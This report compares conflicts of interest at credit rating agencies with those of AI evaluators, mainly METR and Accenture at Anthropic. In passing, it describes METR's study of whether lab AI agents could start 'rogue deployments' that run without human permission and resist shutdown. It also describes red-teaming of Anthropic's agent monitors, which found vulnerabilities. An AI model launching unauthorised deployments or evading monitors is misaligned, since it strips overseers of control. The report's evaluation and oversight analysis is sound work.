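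In DeAngelo's account, a firm with a bigger reputation has more to lose by cheating. The model adds that a good reputation also makes an inflated rating worth buying. It doesn't establish how much of an agency's income has to come from simpler work, but the industry was moving in the dangerous direction, toward more complex products. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as structured finance grew.

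*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; journal version 2012) examines whether more competition among agencies would help. In the model, an agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the proposal and pays only if it wants the rating published. An agency that calls a bad investment good earns the fee but damages its reputation if the investment defaults. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, and others take ratings at face value.

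Investors can learn more from two ratings than from one, which is the usual argument for competition between agencies. But a second agency also gives the issuer another chance to get a favourable rating and sell to trusting investors. Bolton and colleagues found that the second effect is larger under a wide range of assumptions, so the market works better with one agency than with two. The result depends on there being enough trusting investors, and it is weak evidence about markets in which buyers check the ratings themselves.

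The model also predicts that ratings will be more inflated for issuers that bring an agency more business, and in booms, when defaults are rare and fewer investors ask questions. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, likewise argue that the value of a reputation varies with the state of the economy. Reputation may therefore restrain agencies least during booms, when they rate the most bonds.

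### Evidence from corporate bonds

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared.

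Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the increase in S&P's ratings. The increase averaged about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a whole category, and it saved issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points of interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

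Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined the same switch and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than investor-paid ones. Companies that received more optimistic ratings also later earned higher profits. The proposed explanation is that companies share private information more readily with an agency when they have a contract with it.

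This considerably weakens the case against the issuer-pays model, at least for ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s. The pattern by fee size still looks suspicious, but the issuers that paid the most may also have shared the most information. Some later comparisons favour agencies paid by investors. Cornaggia and Cornaggia, for example, found that Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, produced more accurate and timely ratings than Moody's.

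Research suggests that the effect of competition on ratings depends on who pays the competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied Fitch's growth by comparing its market share across industries. According to Griffin and colleagues, the study's main finding was that competition from Fitch lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings by inflating them. This fits the model of Bolton and colleagues. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons, and market share is only an indirect measure of the pressure on an analyst.

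Xia (2014) studied a different sort of rival, Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings, especially of companies that outsiders find hard to assess. Fitch and the two larger agencies were competing for the same issuers' fees, so leniency could win business. Issuers could not reward Egan-Jones for a lenient rating, and investors could use its ratings to notice when S&P's were too generous.

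Investors have biases too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out that an investor who owns a company's bonds may want a high rating, while one who has bet against the company may want a low one. Either could pressure an agency that depends on a few large subscribers.

### Evidence from structured finance

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. In 84% of the cases where the two differed, the agency's share was larger. On average, the agency added 12.1 percentage points to the model's AAA share.

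The agency's adjustments increased the AAA share most for the weakest CDOs. In the fifth of the sample with the lowest scores, the model would have rated 42.6% of the average CDO AAA, but the agency rated 69.4% AAA. In the top fifth, the adjustment was close to zero. The agency also departed from its published limits on the chance of default. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA tranches met its own AAA standard, and most of the others met the standard for AA.

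Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons analysts might have had to overrule the model, including the experience of the CDO's managers and protections such as insurance, but none explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, the opposite of what one would expect if analysts had been adding useful information. The researchers estimated that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average if the agency had followed its model and standards. Griffin and Tang (2012) reported the same pattern of adjustments and downgrades in the published article.

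This doesn't prove that the agency made the adjustments to win fees. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang came closer to testing the motive by comparing S&P with Moody's. They distinguished shopping, where agencies maintain their standards and issuers pick the most favorable rating, from catering, where agencies lower their standards to keep the business.

In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If shopping alone explained the ratings, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. The two agencies also agreed suspiciously often. Among jointly rated tranches that at least one agency rated AAA, they gave identical ratings to 96.3% of the money involved. Yet in the 716 CDOs for which the researchers had both agencies' assumptions, the estimated chances of default differed by 30% on average.

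Both agencies seem to have closed the gap by moving towards the more lenient view. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P granted about 7% more than its own model allowed. Moody's also adjusted upwards, by 3.5%, when S&P took the more lenient view of the underlying loans. These adjustments predicted later downgrades. The worked example above therefore understates the problem, because it assumes that the threat of losing a customer doesn't affect the agencies' opinions.

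According to earlier work by Griffin and Tang, the S&P group that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the group that monitored existing ones. Banks were paying for new ratings, so the first group had more business to lose. The disagreement resembles the one between Andersen's Houston partners and its accounting specialists.

### Better ratings for bigger customers

If fees influence ratings, agencies should be most lenient with the issuers that pay them the most. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received more favourable ratings than small ones, and that the large issuers' securities later performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields on these securities, so they had apparently recognised part of the bias in the ratings.

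Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, directly measured the relationship between each issuer and each agency. Between 1999 and 2011, for example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more rating business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland treated the two about equally. Such differences let the researchers control for anything constant about an issuer, such as its general competence or reputation. They also adjusted for loan quality and for protections such as cash reserves.

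Their final sample had 672 deals and 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They converted each deal's ratings into the interest premium that investors typically demanded at those grades. A one-standard-deviation increase in the business shared between an issuer and an agency lowered this implied premium by 41% of its average. The effect appeared at all three agencies. It was stronger for deals with many tranches and for those issued during the 2004 to 2006 boom, as the theory predicts.

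That is a large effect, but 620 of the 672 deals were European, so the figure may not apply to American subprime bonds. Cause could also run the other way, with banks bringing more deals to agencies that already viewed their products favourably. The agency would profit from leniency in either case, but in the second its analysts would not have bent their judgement for a customer.

### The agencies' reply, and bad models

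S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that there was "no evidence of any misconduct by our analysts". The SEC had examined more than two million emails without finding that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accepted that the direct evidence of wrongdoing was mainly a few embarrassing messages, including one in which an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

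The Justice Department's 2013 lawsuit against S&P quoted a 2004 company memorandum stating that the managers responsible for client relationships should be consulted about rating criteria. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.5bn.

The agencies could also point out that they published their methods and that banks could run the models themselves. But investors could not tell from the published methods how far a particular rating departed from the model. Griffin and colleagues recommended that agencies report every such adjustment, along with the fees they received.

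Sharma attributed the failures to historical data, which had led S&P to underestimate what was coming. Many economists agree that the models were poor. A common error was to assume that mortgages in different parts of the country would not default together, which made pools of them look much safer than they were. Lenders had also lowered their standards, and some borrowers or brokers had lied on applications, which even an agency with no conflict of interest could have missed.

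Bad models and bad incentives explain different parts of the evidence. Errors in the models can explain why their results were too optimistic, but not why agencies gave higher ratings than the models supported, or why they did so most when a competitor was more lenient. But these upward adjustments alone did not cause the collapse. Without them, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, which is still investment grade, and many of these tranches suffered heavy losses. Incentives may also have slowed the correction of the models, since an agency that adopted stricter assumptions before its rivals would have lost business.

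Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, makes the best case that incompetence mattered more than fees. Sales of new subprime bonds had practically stopped by the end of 2007, so S&P could no longer hope to win fees for rating them and had every reason to repair its reputation. But in April 2008, it still gave its top rating to 24 of the 292 subprime bonds on which UBS expected investors to lose money, and an investment-grade rating to 96. Lucas concludes that S&P had lost its skill at analysing credit after decades of not needing it.

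The episode is weaker evidence than Lucas suggests. S&P still rated other kinds of debt for the same banks, and prompt downgrades would have meant admitting earlier mistakes while investors were looking for someone to sue. Lucas also contributed to the UBS forecasts he uses as a benchmark, though they proved right or even too mild. But he identifies a real weakness in proposals that change only who pays, because an agency with no incentive to inflate ratings still needs a reason to make them accurate.

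### The Franken amendment

New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, made the first attempt to change how issuers paid. In 2008 he reached an agreement with the three agencies that required issuers to pay them in advance, whatever rating they proposed. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for the best one. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommended that agencies also disclose every rating an issuer had asked for. They warned that an agency with a guaranteed fee might put less effort into accuracy, so regulators might have to check its methods.

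Senator Al Franken proposed to take the choice of agency away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for his amendment to what became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis. The amendment covered structured products, not ordinary corporate bonds. A board supervised by the SEC, with a majority of members representing investors, would have assigned an agency to give each product its first rating. The board could have used a lottery or a rota and would have reviewed the agencies' performance. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings and could have bought further ones from agencies of their choice.

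Senate and House negotiators dropped the amendment. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea for two years and then create an assignment system if it considered one necessary or appropriate. Any such system had to use the Senate's design unless the SEC found a better one.

Opponents argued that investors might take an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to improve. A board that tried to reward accuracy would also have had trouble measuring it, because highly rated bonds seldom default in normal times, so several years of good results may reveal little. The SEC's report, published in December 2012, recommended a round-table discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not create an assignment system.

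Assigning rating agencies to issuers therefore remains untested, although researchers have tried assigning environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The amendment might have stopped issuers from shopping for their first rating, but an issuer unhappy with the result could have paid another agency for a better one. The amendment's effect would have depended on whether investors gave more weight to the assigned rating.

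### The rules since then

American issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies. In 2014 the SEC tightened its rules, forbidding staff involved in sales and marketing from taking part in ratings and requiring agencies to publish more about their past performance. Under an earlier rule, a bank that hires an agency to rate a structured product must make the information it gives that agency available to other recognised agencies, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings.

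The European Union went further to curb ratings shopping. It requires agencies to disclose the structured products that issuers have shown them for an initial review, even if the issuer then hires another agency. Issuers of structured products must also obtain ratings from at least two agencies.

Regulators have also reduced their reliance on ratings. According to Lucas, American bank regulation no longer uses them, nor do the capital rules for insurers that hold mortgage-backed securities. An inflated rating is less useful to an investor who does not need it to satisfy a regulator. Lucas would also require agencies to earn part of their income by selling research to investors, who would have little reason to buy it from an agency with poor judgement.

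According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strictly limits what auditors may sell to their clients, while rating agencies still face conflicts of interest because they earn income from consulting and other services.

Recent evidence suggests that the underlying problem persists. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied companies with loans that become more expensive if their credit rating falls. Agencies were less likely to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, and were slower to act when they did downgrade them. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients, and it continued after the settlements with the US government. The banks that made the loans charged more to allow for the inflated ratings, but investors who later bought the loans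 did not fully account for them.

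## METR, which takes no fees from labs but relies on their tokens and access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI labs without charging them, unlike auditors and rating agencies, which take fees from the companies they judge. It started as a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in 2023. It measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether the labs could lose control of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company and gave METR as his example.

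METR still uses the labs' models free of charge and needs their permission to see anything that isn't public. Some of its donors have also invested in labs. Its record gives some idea of how much these ties matter when labs pay no fees.

### Who pays METR

Donations provide nearly all of METR's income. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, through which the conference organisation TED raises money from groups of donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the donors gave about $38m for a joint project with the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and about $17m of this supported work at METR.

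On its website, METR also thanks the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, among others. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Raising money has become much easier. On its *Updates* page, METR mentions commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026, more than four times its share of the Audacious grant.

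METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?*. Without that rule, a lab's wealthy staff could become important donors even if the lab gave nothing. The wording covers current employees but doesn't mention investors or former employees who still own shares.

Because METR takes no fees from labs, no lab can cut its budget by taking its business elsewhere. METR's donors may also discipline it in a way that a commercial evaluator's customers would not. If METR were caught hiding a problem, it could lose much of its funding, because a foundation that pays for early warnings about AI would have good reason to stop. A lab looking for leniency would have no reason to leave a commercial evaluator caught doing the same.

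### Free tokens

Labs charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. METR uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens.

The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers METR's free tokens effectively a payment. Tokens are the main product labs sell, and METR could in theory resell its own for many millions of dollars. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of doing so, but argues that an organisation that accepts valuable goods from a company is not independent of it, even if it refuses the company's cash.

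The objection is stronger for research and engineering than for testing unreleased models. An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without running it on the lab's computers, and paying to do so would leave METR just as reliant on the lab's permission. But METR could do much of its research and engineering with models that anyone can buy. Free tokens save it money on that work, and with $71m in new commitments it could presumably pay for at least some of them.

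Limits on fee dependence would not cover this kind of support unless someone assigned it a monetary value. Suppose METR spent $30m of donations in a year and received tokens worth $5m from one lab. The lab would supply 14% of METR's resources, just under the 15% threshold that accountants use. If the tokens were worth $10m, the share would be 25%. These figures are invented. On its website, METR describes the tokens as significant but gives no value for them, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual share.

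### The conflict-of-interest policy

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes in full a test from METR's policy. METR staff write down every potential conflict of the people working on a risk assessment and what each person contributed. They then imagine publishing the whole account and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less.

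This is a test of independence in appearance, and on paper it is stricter than the SEC's, because a reasonable outsider could have noticeably less trust in an assessment long before deciding that METR was incapable of impartial judgement.

But METR applies the test to itself. Its staff have to guess how a stranger would view colleagues they know and probably trust, and no regulator can overrule them if they guess wrong. The test is also about individual staff, whereas free tokens and access benefit everyone at METR, so removing one conflicted person from a project does not address those benefits.

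METR also has an intellectual stake in some of what it assesses. It helped develop the idea that labs should set safeguards according to measured capabilities, and many labs have since adopted policies based on it. Andersen likewise audited transactions it had advised on. METR's conflict is much milder, since it earned no fees from the policies' success, but an organisation may be slow to conclude that an approach it promoted doesn't work.

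### Access as a currency

Labs give METR access in return for a credible outside assessment, and METR can use the access to attract donations. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, highlights its "unprecedented access" to the labs' models and information. If a lab stopped cooperating, METR would lose the material for its most distinctive reports and perhaps, in time, some donors.

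In the inequality d × V > e × L, V was the future profit from a client. For METR, V is the value of future access, including the research it makes possible. V is probably large, because METR cannot get such access anywhere else. METR's staff also believe that losing control of AI could be catastrophic, so they may sincerely think that keeping access does more good than winning an argument over one paragraph. An evaluator could therefore give way even if it had no interest in money.

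METR has some bargaining power too. Anthropic has publicly committed to outside evaluation and would be embarrassed if METR withdrew or complained of obstruction. Anthropic would be less embarrassed if it had other evaluators to point to, and it already works with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consultancy that is also its business partner. It has held early discussions with several more organisations.

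Access usually comes with a duty of confidentiality. METR (2026) sorts its sensitive information, including information about its funding and relationships with labs as well as the labs' own secrets, into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". Such confidentiality is hard to avoid when competitors share secrets with one evaluator, but it may keep the public from seeing some of the facts that would help it judge METR's independence.

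### The Frontier Risk Report

The clearest evidence that access influences METR is in its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. This pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI examined whether AI agents working inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each lab gave METR its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

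Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports to the labs for approval. Under the new agreement, no lab could block the report as a whole, though the labs kept two other powers. METR sent them the draft a week before publication only as a courtesy.

One was a silent exit. Until a lab approved the release of its non-public information, it could leave the study for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. METR wrote each lab a private report before asking for this approval, so a lab could apparently read what METR thought of it and then withdraw. Banks had a similar option with rating agencies before the financial crisis. The four named labs stayed in, but readers cannot tell whether any others left.

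The labs could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that this was subjective and that the labs had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

METR said it had accepted these terms because its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the study's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the labs.

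Overseers rarely admit this. The chairman of Enron's audit committee had never heard an auditor concede that it was too close to management. METR made the admission in the report itself and added, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

METR may well be right that the main conclusions would have been the same. Careful writers drop claims that are weak and beside the point, but METR's explanation mentions only unflattering ones. If an evaluator removes weak criticism and keeps equally weak praise, its report can be too kind overall even if every sentence is defensible. The experiments on auditors also suggest that people who want to stay on good terms with a client underestimate the strength of criticism of that client without noticing. METR's confidence in its conclusions, though sincere, is therefore limited evidence that the bias was small.

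The comparisons METR avoided might have helped governments and customers, who often have to choose between labs. But METR could not force any lab to take part, and stricter terms might have produced a report on two labs, or none. METR described the pilot as an excellent step forward but "not designed to provide robust accountability", and called for clearer standards on disclosure.

### The embedded team at Anthropic

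Anthropic offered better terms later in the year. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

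In the same announcement, Anthropic said that to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition if one ignores the tokens. It is harder to argue that METR meets the operational condition, since the team works on Anthropic's premises, with Anthropic's equipment, for as long as Anthropic allows. Any embedded evaluator would have this problem unless a law guaranteed its place.

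Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges considers the comparison absurd because a bank cannot expel its supervisors and can face penalties for ignoring them, whereas Anthropic can expel METR. METR's main power is to publish, so its influence depends heavily on what Anthropic lets it publish.

The terms of three METR publications from 2026 differ in this respect:

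| Publication | What the lab could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Leave silently; redact its own non-public information | Labs removed some supporting details |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risks (October) | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

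Anthropic had more power over the October review than over the others, but used it less. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR had agreed to the review before the new terms existed, and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers did not change any conclusion during Anthropic's check.

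The November team had seen far more, so it also knew far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Better access can therefore lead to a public report with more gaps. A lab's formal rights are a poor guide to how much of the evidence will reach the public.

### The November assessment

In its November study, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

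METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It was quite unsure of this and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR based much of the estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

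Evaluators who have to choose a headline number from such a wide range are using their judgement, and readers would want to see what guided it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that readers largely can't. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Much of the missing evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure about them.

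Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Helping every lab move faster could make AI more dangerous, but it would also help Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic therefore has both safety and commercial reasons for the same redactions, and an outsider cannot tell which led to a particular one.

Unlike in some earlier work, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

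Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had criticised this kind of reliance on trust about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. She also argued that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too young for a simple audit, because auditors have no settled methods to apply and labs seldom make claims precise enough to verify. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, and an evaluator's independence can only partly substitute for that scrutiny.

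### What METR has found at Anthropic

METR has published several findings that were probably unwelcome to Anthropic. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later did similar work at OpenAI.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models automating research posed little risk of catastrophe. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published both this criticism and an updated review, so readers can see what it thought before Anthropic responded. The updated review took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, and an appendix lists the differences between the two.

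METR and Anthropic disagreed a third time over the next version of the same argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's report, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR could criticize the public wording only because it had access to the private figures.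 It calculated from them that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

So far Anthropic has not punished METR for such findings. It gave METR far more access five months after the critical review in May. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a lab will stop working with an evaluator that criticises it.

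This evidence comes from mild cases, though. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and wording, but in November it still agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could accept the criticism with little harm to its business and gain a reputation for openness. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to sell might cost the company billions of dollars, and none of METR's published reviews of Anthropic contains such a finding. The rating agencies also looked reliable for decades, until the fees for complex products became very large.

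METR's small size also limits what it can find. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. Even an unbiased team of two or three can miss a great deal in eleven weeks.

### Donors with shares in labs

An evaluator that takes no money from labs can still take money from people who own stakes in them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is the broadest study of evaluators' funding. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model and its tests, and traces each of 519 evaluations to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders.

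The labs did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and others did the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appeared in the documents of several labs, and some received money from labs they helped to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provided much of the funding, which was more concentrated than chance would explain. This concentration matters because one donor's conflict of interest could affect many evaluators at once. The study relied on what evaluators and funders disclose, and it did not test whether funding changed any results.

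Bak-Coleman argues that this structure makes the evaluators' independence an illusion. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and he doubts that placing a nonprofit in the middle removes the influence. Some investors have transferred their shares to charitable vehicles, but he thinks this misses the point because the public cannot see anyone's intentions and has to judge the structure.

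The donor critics mention most often is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bass (2026) alleged on social media that their foundation, Good Ventures, holds more than $7bn of Anthropic stock, and concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". The size of the holding remains an allegation, and even if the figure is correct, it doesn't follow that METR is on Anthropic's payroll.

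Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. It is less clear how much of the stock they or their foundations still hold.

METR's list of donors does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, but it ends with "many others", so either could still be a donor. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its ties with Coefficient Giving, which supported the Alignment Research Center when METR was part of it. But METR's recent funding includes $10m from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

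The list does include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt founded with his wife, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money. METR therefore takes money linked to at least two early investors in Anthropic, which its rule against donations from lab employees doesn't prevent.

Other evaluators rely much more openly on such a donor. Epoch AI is a research group that tests AI models and tracks progress in the field. Its *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient Giving of $8.5m in April 2025 and $22.7m in October 2026.

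The critics seldom explain how a donor's shares would change an evaluator's findings. One possibility is that a damaging report would lower the value of the shares and leave the donor with less to give, but rough numbers suggest that this effect is small. Bass's highest figure for the Good Ventures stake is $7.7bn. If a METR report reduced its value by 1%, or $77m, a foundation that gives away 5% of its assets each year would give about $3.9m less. If METR normally received a twentieth of the foundation's grants, it would lose about $190,000 a year, a trivial sum for an organisation that raised $71m in six months. Even a 10% fall in the shares would cost METR only about $1.9m a year.

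METR could lose much more money by displeasing a donor, because a foundation can decline to renew a grant. But donors who worry about AI enough to fund evaluators presumably want to hear bad news, and some may value it more than their shares. Outsiders cannot see which motive is stronger, so the shares harm the appearance of METR's independence more than one would expect from the arithmetic.

A stake in one lab could also bias an evaluator against that lab's rivals. Harsh findings about OpenAI would tend to help an investor in Anthropic. METR avoided comparing labs in its Frontier Risk Report, but such comparisons would have been one way to check for this bias.

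### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

People who evaluate AI labs often know the labs' employees well. Gyges quotes a disclosure by METR that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Financial auditors can't audit a client if their personal ties to its managers are too close. Gyges thinks the same rules would probably bar METR from evaluating Anthropic.

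Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving.

In another case, METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined only after the investigation ended, and METR pointed out that it takes no money from the leading labs.

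The reply about dates answers the most serious charge, that a board member's spouse was investigating the company. It is less reassuring about the appearance of a conflict, since board appointments usually take time to arrange and outsiders cannot know when the discussions began. The reply about money doesn't address the family tie.

An evaluator's employee who hopes to work at a lab also has a reason not to antagonize it. Some American audit inspectors were in a similar position because they wanted jobs at KPMG. METR tries to compete by offering base salaries it describes as "competitive with top AI labs", but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares, which have made many lab employees rich.

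People also move from the labs to METR, as an Anthropic employee had recently done when Curi's article appeared. AI companies and safety officials told her that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has worked on Anthropic's models does know where the weaknesses are likely to be, but may also have friends on the team that built them and still own Anthropic shares.

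## Accenture at Anthropic, a paid evaluator and business partner

On 18 September 2026, about four weeks before it described METR's new access, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would also place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and Accenture also makes money by helping its clients use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. METR has neither tie, since it doesn't charge labs or sell their products.

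### The September agreement

The evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business that Accenture (2026) announced in January it would buy, without giving the price. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), their work includes red-teaming models, assessing whether models behave as intended, and testing safeguards against misuse. Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. Anthropic also expects them to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments.

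Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described them as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording. Each $1bn is an expected investment rather than a contract price, and could cover recruitment, training, software and computing as well as fees. Anthropic did not say how much of its share would go to Accenture.

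The agreement isn't exclusive, and both companies plan to work with other evaluators and AI developers, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026). Anthropic doesn't need any particular evaluator, but it has a reason to want several because it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

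Accenture's own $1bn is a lot to spend on a service that few customers buy today. Like the auditors in DeAngelo's account, it presumably hopes to earn the money back later, from labs and perhaps from companies that want to know whether a model is safe to use. The investment gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic as a client, but also a reason to avoid a scandal, which could make its evaluators worthless to everyone else.

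### What the companies have not disclosed

Several terms that would help outsiders judge Accenture's independence do not appear to be public:

- how much Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations
- how many evaluators will work at Anthropic
- what they may publish, and whether Anthropic can redact or veto it
- what happens if their findings conflict with Anthropic's own account

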